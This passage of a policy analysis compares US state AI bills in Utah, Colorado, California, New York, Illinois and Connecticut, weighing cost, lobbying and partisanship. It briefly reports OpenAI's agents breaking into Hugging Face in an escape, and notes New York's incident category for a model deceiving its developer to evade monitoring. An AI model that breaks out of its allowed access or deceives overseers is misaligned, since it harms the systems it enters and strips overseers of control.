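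This is plausible but probably not decisive. Republican leaders in Congress had tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws, and their argument against a patchwork of state laws applied to any such law. The promise about child safety also covered only part of HB 286, since most of the bill's duties concerned safety plans and incidents in general.

The memo angered other Republicans. On 3 March more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). One signatory, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was overhauling his own bill to deny AI legal personhood. In Florida, an "AI Bill of Rights" backed by Governor Ron DeSantis passed the state Senate, but the Republican House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Republicans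 were disagreeing with each other over whether states should regulate AI at all, so neither party label nor subject explains this pattern very well.

The White House's opposition may have made the bill look disloyal to Republicans in Fiefia's district, but they still nominated him. In June he beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, by more than two to one in the Republican primary, and he is now senator-elect.

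### Votes and polls

Party votes are clearer evidence of how the parties label discrimination rules than of how they label frontier rules. Most Republicans in Colorado's House opposed the 2024 act, but its replacement passed almost unanimously, so most Republican legislators must have voted for it. They could have welcomed the lighter paperwork or the end of the duty to prevent discrimination, so the votes do not show whether ideology or cost motivated them.

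Frontier rules are less consistently tied to one party. California, New York and Illinois enacted theirs under Democratic governors, but Utah's committee vote shows that Republicans would support similar duties when another Republican proposed them. A committee vote carries fairly little political risk, because members know that a bill may never reach the floor, and this one came before the White House's opposition was public.

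Republican voters are less hostile to AI rules than the White House is. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. It found that 65 percent of Americans, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

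The 24-point gap shows that party matters, but a Republican politician who supports some AI regulation is still siding with most Republican voters. However, the result covers AI regulation in general, so a respondent who wants less government influence over what chatbots say and stricter rules on bioweapons could have answered either way. To measure whether the partisan label spreads, a pollster would have to ask about discrimination rules and frontier rules separately. It would help to tell a random half of the respondents that Democrats had proposed both. If that information reduced Republican support for the frontier rule as much as for the discrimination rule, the partisan label would be spreading to the frontier rule.

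### Labels that moved

Trump's order against "woke AI" is itself a rule about bias in AI, so the labels are less fixed than that phrase suggests. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing their system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), their evaluations or other documents. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the rule and did not fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model. Colorado's 2024 act also relied on evaluations and documents. The two rules differ mainly in whom they protect, since Trump was worried about political bias and Colorado about biased decisions on jobs and housing.

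In Congress, members of both parties have put their concerns about bias into the same frontier bill. Hendrix notes that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act included a free speech section that called for a study of censorship and of officials pressuring AI companies. The draft also preserved state anti-discrimination law. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, told him that states would "keep their teeth" on AI in hiring, housing, healthcare and credit. Each party could therefore support duties on the largest developers without giving up its position on bias.

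AI accidents may have helped separate catastrophic risk from the older partisan dispute. In November 2026, after a summer of accidents, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, it already has more than two dozen members and is chaired by two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. The caucus plans to help write bills, assess the causes when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus cannot pass legislation, and two dozen members are a small share of the House, but it gives Republicans a way to support safety rules without joining a Democratic campaign. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group led by the former Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, does the same.

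The leading House bill on catastrophic risk will look more Democratic if Trahan advances her revised frontier bill without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. But their main public disagreement is over how much power states should keep, and it has little to do with discrimination.

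## Why California vetoed workplace AI rules and signed a frontier law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the frontier law, on 29 September 2025 and vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work, on 13 October. A third bill, AB 1018, covered automated decisions far beyond the workplace, but its author shelved it in September.

The same governor and legislature dealt with all three bills in the same session, so California offers something close to a controlled comparison. But one large flaw is that SB 53 was a second attempt at a frontier law, after Newsom vetoed the first in 2024, while SB 7 was reaching him for the first time.

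### The frontier bill that failed first

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have applied only to developers of very large models. It would have required them to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, submit their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held a developer liable if one of these models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

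The bill covered few firms but still met strong opposition, as Wilson's account of concentrated costs predicts. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes staunch resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, but the Chamber of Commerce and others urged a veto.

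Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law on large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He wrote little about compliance cost, though he mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation and opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

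Newsom rejected some of the usual arguments against state frontier laws. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence.

Newsom also pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. So in 2024 he preferred rules about present harms, the reverse of his choice a year later. Those laws may have made his veto of the frontier bill easier to defend, because he could show that he was already acting on AI. If so, harm-based rules hurt the frontier bill because they were popular, not because they provoked a backlash.

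### What SB 53 gave up

Along with the veto, the state announced a group of experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to "help California develop workable guardrails", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured protecting whistleblowers, collecting incident reports, using outside evaluators more and making developers disclose more about safety. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a UC Berkeley researcher who helped shape the report, told CalMatters (2025) that she had witnessed corporate influence and pushback during the work.

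Wiener's next bill, SB 53, differed greatly from SB 1047. It covered disclosure, whistleblowers and incident reports, and left outside evaluation mostly voluntary.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Submitted to the attorney general | Published by the developer |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| If a model causes harm | Attorney general could hold the developer liable | Penalties only for breaking the law's own duties |
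| Suppliers of computing power | Had duties | No duties |
| New state board | Yes | No |
| Governor's decision | Vetoed | Signed |

The liability clause was arguably SB 1047's core provision, because it would have given developers a reason to care whether their safety frameworks worked. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a thin framework and follows it has complied, even if its model later contributes to a disaster.

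SB 53 kept the fault that Newsom had written most about. It still selects developers by the size of their models, regardless of where those models are used. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because of its threshold, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53's much lighter duties better explain his change of mind, although the experts' report may also have persuaded him that a law confined to large developers was worth having.

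Lighter duties also changed the lobbying. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, so he could no longer assume that the leading laboratories were united against it.

### SB 7 and "the most innocuous tools"

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, wrote SB 7 and called it the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Employers would also have had to give workers 30 days' notice before using such a system, and workers could have asked once a year for the data used to discipline or fire them.

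According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, SB 7 would have required these notices for virtually all employment decisions, including hiring, promotions and job assignments as well as firing, and it covered both employees and independent contractors. A company that used software only to assign shifts would have had to notify everyone in advance.

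McNerney had already scaled back the bill. CalMatters reported that in the bill's last days in the legislature, he removed the right to appeal a decision made by AI, along with a ban on predicting workers' political beliefs, emotional states or neural data (measurements of activity in the nervous system). The penalties were also small, at $500 for violations according to BillTrack50, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53.

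Opponents focused on how many employers and tools the bill covered. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Newsom, state senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 targeted businesses of every size and regulated low-risk tools even when a human took part in the decision. He added that it did not bind unions.

Newsom agreed with much of this. In his veto message, quoted by National Law Review, he shared McNerney's concern that unregulated systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He had made nearly the same complaint about SB 1047, whose standards he thought were too strict for basic functions.

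According to Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, he also wrote that SB 7 overlapped with new rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which give employees notice of automated decisions, access to information and some rights to opt out. He could not have made that objection to a frontier bill, because California had no comparable agency rules on catastrophic risk.

The overlap was only partial. The agency narrowed its rules in 2025 before finishing them. An earlier draft covered tools that substantially helped a person make a decision, but the final version covers only tools that replace or substantially replace human judgement. An employer whose managers properly review a tool's scores can therefore fall outside the agency's rules. SB 7 would have covered many such employers, which was one of Choi's complaints.

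The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) thanked Newsom for the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach". McNerney gave them a chance to do so within months.

### The fight over AB 1018

AB 1018 was California's closest equivalent to Colorado's 2024 act. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, had been trying to pass such a law for three years. The 2025 version covered decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care, insurance, lending, criminal justice and government benefits. Developers would have had to test their systems for bias. Businesses and public agencies would have had to tell people when they used a system for an important decision, correct mistakes within 30 days and let people appeal. A developer that skipped its impact assessment could have been fined up to $25,000 per violation.

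The bill had solid support among legislators. The Assembly passed it 50–16 in June 2025, and Senate committees approved it 11–2 and 5–2, according to the California Senate Rules Committee. The California branch of the Service Employees International Union and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, sponsored it. Wiener, who wrote both frontier bills, voted for it in committee.

AB 1018 had more than 70 opponents, including technology companies, hospitals, the health care provider Kaiser Permanente and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which complained of costs "well beyond" California's borders. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Nvidia, ran a video campaign warning of higher costs and fewer jobs. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity said she had seen more lobbyists try to kill AB 1018 in one week than any other AI bill.

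Some of the most damaging cost complaints came from government. The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, estimated that AB 1018 would cost the state up to $300 million a year. In its *Senate Floor Alert*, the council said it shared the bill's goal of keeping people responsible for decisions but opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It also warned that the courts might lose the pretrial tools they use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

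These costs were very uncertain. Legislative staff thought that AB 1018 could cost state agencies, local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. But CalMatters found that the California Department of Technology had concluded in May that no state agency used a high-risk automated system, despite evidence to the contrary. If the department was right, state agencies would have had almost nothing to comply with. The courts and local agencies might still have faced large bills, but any estimate of the cost of regulating these systems is hard to trust when the state doesn't reliably know how many it has.

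Late amendments exempted generative AI models and delayed an auditing requirement for developers until 2030. The exemption might have spared the major AI companies most of the bill's effects, yet the opposition continued. On 12 September, hours before the session ended, Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 until 2026. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) said the pause would allow time for talks with the governor's office and others. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed it to the tech industry.

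Newsom never had to decide on AB 1018, but he still influenced its outcome. Gordon thought the bill could have passed and that its supporters held it back to work with Newsom. A bill can stop because a veto is likely, and in that case there is no veto message to explain why.

### A narrower ban on robot bosses

In 2026 McNerney introduced SB 947, another No Robo Bosses Act, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions. The state Senate passed it 29–9, according to EIN Presswire's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

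SB 947 kept the ban on relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. Tobey, Carr and Atleson write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other American state has such a ban. If an employer relies primarily on a system, a human must corroborate its output with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it.

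The cuts were mostly to the parts Newsom had criticised. The new law covers only discipline and termination, leaves out independent contractors, and requires a notice only after an employer has relied primarily on a system for such a decision. National Law Review's *California’s AI-in-the-Workplace Legislative Blitz* describes the change from advance notices to notices after the decision as the most notable concession to the governor.

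These cuts should save employers a lot of work. Under SB 7, a firm with a scheduling tool and 5,000 workers would have had to notify all of them. Under SB 947, if the firm uses software to help fire 20 people a year, it needs at most 20 notices and 20 human reviews for those dismissals. The number of employers covered hardly changed, because SB 947 has no general exemption for small businesses and also applies to public employers.

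Employers still have reasons to worry, because the law does not define "primarily relies". National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* expects litigation over the phrase. A decision that uses productivity scores, attendance records or customer ratings could fall under the law. CalChamber had asked for a targeted approach in 2025, but according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, it led the opposition to this more targeted bill and complained that its definitions were too broad.

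So California legislators did pass a narrower harm-based rule, SB 947, once they had cut its costs, and they kept its central ban. Colorado, by contrast, dropped its duty to prevent discrimination. But SB 947 no longer covers hiring, the use of AI that had worried legislators in Colorado and Brussels, so it does not protect job applicants whom biased software rejects.

AB 1883 revived another part of SB 7 as a separate bill. It bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotions or collect neural data, much as SB 7 would have done before McNerney's late cuts. Newsom signed it too, although Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes* reports that he asked the legislature to refine its scope. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, counts both laws as victories and credits labour groups with championing them. Because the workplace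 rules were split into smaller bills, an objection to one no longer endangered the others.

### Cheaper, but still dead

Bauer-Kahan tried the same approach with AB 1018 and failed. The bill came off the Senate's inactive file on 21 August 2026, ten days before the session ended, and she made deep cuts. The successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018* dropped a right to opt out, then outside audits, and finally impact assessments. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from a business group in Orange County, lists other concessions. Several duties applied only when a decision went against someone, companies had 30 days instead of five to send certain notices, and health care companies got special provisions.

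OCBC called these meaningful improvements but still opposed the bill. It objected to any new California-only compliance and liability framework, and to possible lawsuits against small and mid-sized businesses. No amendment to the details could have met that objection. The bill missed the deadline for a final Senate vote and died, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

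What remained of AB 1018 looked much like the law that Colorado had passed almost unanimously three months earlier. Both required vendors to give their customers information and gave people a notice and an appeal after an adverse decision. But if Colorado's legislators had done nothing, a stricter act would have taken effect within weeks, so businesses there had good reason to accept a replacement. California's businesses faced no such act and could keep things as they were by delaying the bill until time ran out.

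AB 1018's failure is weaker evidence about cost than it seems, because the bill was revived so late. Ten days is little time to win over opponents or negotiate with a governor, and supporters may have been less enthusiastic once the bill lost its testing requirements. Still, the bill had become much cheaper for companies and did not become law, so cutting costs was not enough by itself.

### Auditors without mandatory audits

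McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had more success with two bills on AI auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. McNerney's SB 813 sets up a system to designate independent verification organisations, which would assess the risks of large AI models. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit an AI system's controls for compliance with California law.

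Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, may not evaluate their own earlier work, and must have no interests that could impair their judgement. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that neither law requires anyone to buy an audit. A company might still buy one because it can help reduce the company's liability for harm caused by AI.

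OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that a Californian regime would further fragment AI rules. Bauer-Kahan argued that the public could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under these laws, companies can still assess themselves unless another law requires an audit.

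Nine days later Newsom went further with Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. It also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face, which may have supplied some of the evidence he said was missing then.

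### Four explanations

The bills Newsom decided on, together with AB 1018, don't fully fit any of four possible explanations for his choices: compliance cost, the number of firms a bill covered, support from AI developers, or his own politics.

| Bill | Whom it covered | Business reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A few developers and their computing suppliers | OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed | Vetoed, 2024 |
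| SB 53 | A few developers | Anthropic supported | Signed, 2025 |
| SB 7 | Nearly all employers | CalChamber opposed | Vetoed, 2025 |
| AB 1018 | Vendors and users of decision software | More than 70 opponents | Shelved in 2025, died in 2026 |
| SB 947 | Nearly all employers | CalChamber opposed | Signed, 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | OpenAI supported, Business Software Alliance opposed | Signed, 2026 |

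The number of firms each bill covered is the least convincing explanation for the different outcomes. SB 1047 covered very few firms and failed, partly because Newsom thought it covered too few kinds of model, while SB 947 covers almost every employer and passed. Breadth mattered in another sense, because Newsom disliked duties triggered by harmless uses, and both workplace and frontier bills had that problem.

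Cost is a better explanation. Newsom twice vetoed a bill and later signed a successor that required much less of the companies it covered. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 947 almost a year after vetoing SB 7. On this account, the contrast in autumn 2025 was partly an accident of timing, because the frontier bill had already been revised after a veto when the workplace bill reached him for the first time. AB 1018 doesn't fit this pattern. Newsom also never put a figure on the cost of SB 1047, so "too burdensome" may describe his reasoning better than "too expensive".

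Developer support is consistent with all the decisions on frontier bills, but there are only three, counting SB 813 and AB 1405 as one. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of cost, because laboratories are more likely to support bills that require little of them. Developer support cannot explain SB 947, which Newsom signed over CalChamber's objections. Unions wanted that bill, and their organised support may have had the same effect.

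Newsom's politics cannot easily explain why he signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 two weeks apart, since his ambitions were the same on both days. He also signed a harm-based law on the day he vetoed SB 7. It protects children from companion chatbots, a cause with far more public appeal than notices about scheduling software.

Politics better explains Newsom's decision in 2026. He signed SB 947 on the last day he could sign bills before leaving office in January 2027, and one day after President Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with technology companies. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that he used the signing event to attack Trump for failing to regulate AI and would not rule out running for president in 2028. A Democrat who may run for president has reasons to please unions and to look tougher on AI than Trump. SB 947 was also narrower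 than SB 7, which he vetoed in 2025, so nobody can tell whether he would have signed SB 947 that year or SB 7 in 2026.

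## Frontier laws in New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York, Illinois and Connecticut enacted provisions on frontier AI between December 2025 and July 2026, while Colorado was giving up its discrimination law and the EU was postponing its high-risk duties. New York's governor cut the bill heavily before it became law. Illinois's law went further than California's SB 53, and Connecticut put a small frontier provision into a large act on hiring, chatbots and children's safety.

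### What Governor Hochul cut from the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill.

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators then amend it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, proposed in December to replace the text of the RAISE Act with that of California's SB 53, almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill if legislators did not accept her changes. She signed a compromise on 19 December. The amendment containing it became law on 27 March 2026,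 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table compares the bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the enacted text in its *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The middle column draws on Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

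| Duty | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as the proposal |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describes the developer's approach | Describes in detail how the developer handles each risk |
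| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including suspected incidents | Within 15 days, confirmed incidents only | Within 72 hours, including suspected incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bill's core provision would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought an injunction to enforce the ban. The enacted version instead requires a developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards before a release, and to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework promises to hold back dangerous models must therefore do so, but the act doesn't require frameworks to include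 that promise.

Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline but greatly narrowed the definition of an incident. Under the June bill, stolen model weights, failed safety controls or a model acting without a user's request counted as incidents if they gave clear evidence of increased risk. Most of the enacted categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would probably have counted under the June bill, but might not count under the enacted law unless someone was hurt or the agents had deceived OpenAI.

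The June bill also covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Hochul dropped this clause, but the change mattered less than one of Lapowsky's sources suggested. The source complained that she had "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trains models this way. Even under the June bill, a company had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so one that imitated them cheaply would have had no duties.

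In other respects the enacted act is stricter than either the June bill or SB 53. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules and add reporting requirements without new legislation. Large developers must fund the office and, at least every two years, file a statement of who owns them. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* contrasts the office's power to write rules with the arrangement in California, where the state's technology department can only recommend updates to the law's definitions.

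### Cost, lobbying, Washington or California

Hochul's stated reason sounds like a complaint about compliance. In her approval message, she wrote that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). But her amendments did little to reduce paperwork. They added a public report on each new model and regular summaries of the risks from models used internally, neither of which the June bill required. The amendments mainly reduced developers' liability, by cutting the largest fines by 90 percent and removing the ban.

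Opponents nevertheless campaigned on cost. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran advertisements warning that overregulation could wipe out thousands of technology jobs and that the bill was bad for start-ups. Very few start-ups spend $100 million on computing. Safe Superintelligence might have been covered, since it is thought to do large training runs without any revenue, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The arguments resemble those against Colorado's act but fit this bill much less well. The campaign could have borrowed them from fights over harm-based rules, though opponents of all kinds of regulation commonly appeal to jobs and small firms.

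Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked Hochul to veto the act. In the week of her proposal, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one source told Lapowsky.

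Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions. She also received money from both sides. Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reports that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, a trade group, held fundraisers for Hochul. Lapowsky reports that Bores also held one, which raised $250,000 for her campaign. Tech:NYC had publicly asked for a bill closer to California's SB 53, but Lapowsky's sources say it privately preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, so Hochul's first proposal went further than the group wanted. Lobbying therefore explains why the bill moved toward SB 53 better than it explains the specific changes.

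The federal order against state AI laws is a weaker explanation. Hochul sent her proposal to the legislature on 9 December, two days before President Trump signed the order. He had already announced the order, so it could have influenced her, but copying SB 53 would have given New York little protection because SB 53 was open to the same federal challenge. The order also didn't stop her from signing the act eight days later.

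The wish to match SB 53 best explains the RAISE Act's wording, since most of the new text came from that law. Tech:NYC welcomed the result as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). This motive is hard to separate from lobbying, because AI companies had been asking for the same match. With California's law to point to, they could more easily ask New York to weaken its bill rather than drop it. Bores and Gounardes then won back provisions that go further than SB 53, and Bores said they had shown that it was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

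None of these explanations depends on a backlash against discrimination rules. Transformer also cites polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, so public opposition to AI regulation did not force Hochul's decision.

### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, less than two months after Colorado's repeal. It copies most of its definitions and disclosure duties from California, and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

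Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer hires an outside auditor with experience in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. In a report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, describe any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

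Illinois also gives employees more protection than California does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must give monthly updates to anyone who anonymously reports a danger internally, and quarterly summaries to its directors. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, although they would have to pay for audits. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told senators that the company still preferred federal rules but that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could "create a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

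Trade groups led the opposition instead. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA called the audits premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. TechNet's representative objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Two of the companies that would pay most were in favour, the reverse of what Wilson's theory of concentrated costs predicts. They may have thought an audit would be cheap compared with complying with fifty different laws, or expected to pass it easily.

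*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the trade groups' argument weak because auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare and the law will create demand for expertise. This addresses the shortage of auditors better than the lack of standards. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which financial auditors have and frontier safety auditors mostly don't. The EU's experience with its high-risk rules suggests that standards can arrive late even when a law sets a deadline for them.

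NYU Stern's researchers raise the more serious problem that some laboratories make promises too vague to audit, such as a statement that they "may" ask outside experts for advice. Illinois does little to prevent this, because its act only requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic. New York's legislators had insisted on a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each one. The version of the RAISE Act introduced in March 2025 was even stricter, requiring safety protocols specific enough for a third party to tell easily whether the developer had followed them. Legislators dropped this requirement before they passed the bill.

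Even a good audit has a narrow purpose. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape SB 315, pointed out that a developer could follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model. He wants outsiders to judge when a model is ready for release. The bill doesn't provide for this, and it doesn't revive the release ban that New York dropped.

Illinois offers little evidence on whether a state can run an audit regime, because it has left most of the work to private companies. The audit provisions give the Illinois Emergency Management Agency no power to license auditors or reject weak ones. The state therefore does not need a large expert staff, but it depends on auditors whom the laboratories choose and pay, the arrangement that worries Bullock. The agency could reduce the problem by publishing guidance on what an adequate audit includes, as NYU Stern suggests, though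 the guidance would not be binding.

NYU Stern also writes that New York had passed a similar audit duty that was later removed in negotiations. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contains no such duty, so Hochul cannot have removed it. Neither New York nor California had enacted an audit duty. Illinois's SB 315 included one when the Senate passed it after four floor amendments. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

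### Connecticut's bundle

Connecticut legislators had tried to pass broader AI laws before SB 5. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* says the 2025 bill, SB 2, passed the state Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened a veto because he thought it could hamper innovation. Legislators introduced SB 5 in 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *News Connecticut SB 5 AI Regulation 2026* (2026) describes it as a third attempt, narrowed from broad oversight to specific requirements.

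The narrowing removed the kinds of duties that had caused the most trouble in Colorado. Holland & Knight (2026) note that SB 5's employment rules require disclosure but no risk assessments or internal governance, and that the law avoids the term "algorithmic discrimination". According to Freshfields, the law uses the same division between developers and deployers as Colorado's 2024 act but covers only employment, not housing, lending or the other fields in Colorado's act. Vendors don't have to give employers detailed information about how they trained and tested their tools. Individuals cannot sue under the employment rules, and companies get 60 days to correct violations through 2027.

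Connecticut legislators kept some protection against discrimination. An employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming an automated system, and a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias. Connecticut's law therefore gives employers a better reason to test than Colorado's replacement law does, even though it doesn't require testing.

One of SB 5's 39 sections covers frontier developers. Others ban sexually explicit chatbots for minors, require chatbot companies to watch for signs of suicidal thoughts, and make employers tell the state when AI causes a mass layoff. The frontier section applies to anyone doing business in Connecticut who trains a model above the computing threshold used in California and New York, and it takes effect on 1 October 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It bars developers from punishing employees who have good reason to report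 a specific and substantial danger to the public, if those employees work on catastrophic risks or count as whistleblowers under existing state law. Large developers must also set up internal channels for reporting risks.

The Connecticut Senate passed SB 5 by 32 votes to 4 and the House by 131 to 17 (International Business Times UK, *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*). CCIA asked Governor Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it and said that it "strikes a good balance" (MLex, *Connecticut Gov. Lamont signs AI legislation with chatbot, employment provisions*, 2026).

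A harm-based bill and a frontier provision can therefore pass together. But legislators had already removed the most expensive employment duties, so SB 5 is weak evidence of what happens when a frontier provision is tied to a costly discrimination rule. The frontier section was also too small to attract much opposition itself. It was already in the bill in early April, when the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) analysed it, and its main duties were unchanged when the bill reached the governor. The popular rules for children may also have helped the section pass.

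### Bundling, coverage and severity

| | New York | Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based rules in the same act | No | No | Yes |
| Frontier firms covered | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Other firms covered | None | None | Employers, chatbot companies, sellers of AI subscriptions |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |
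| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
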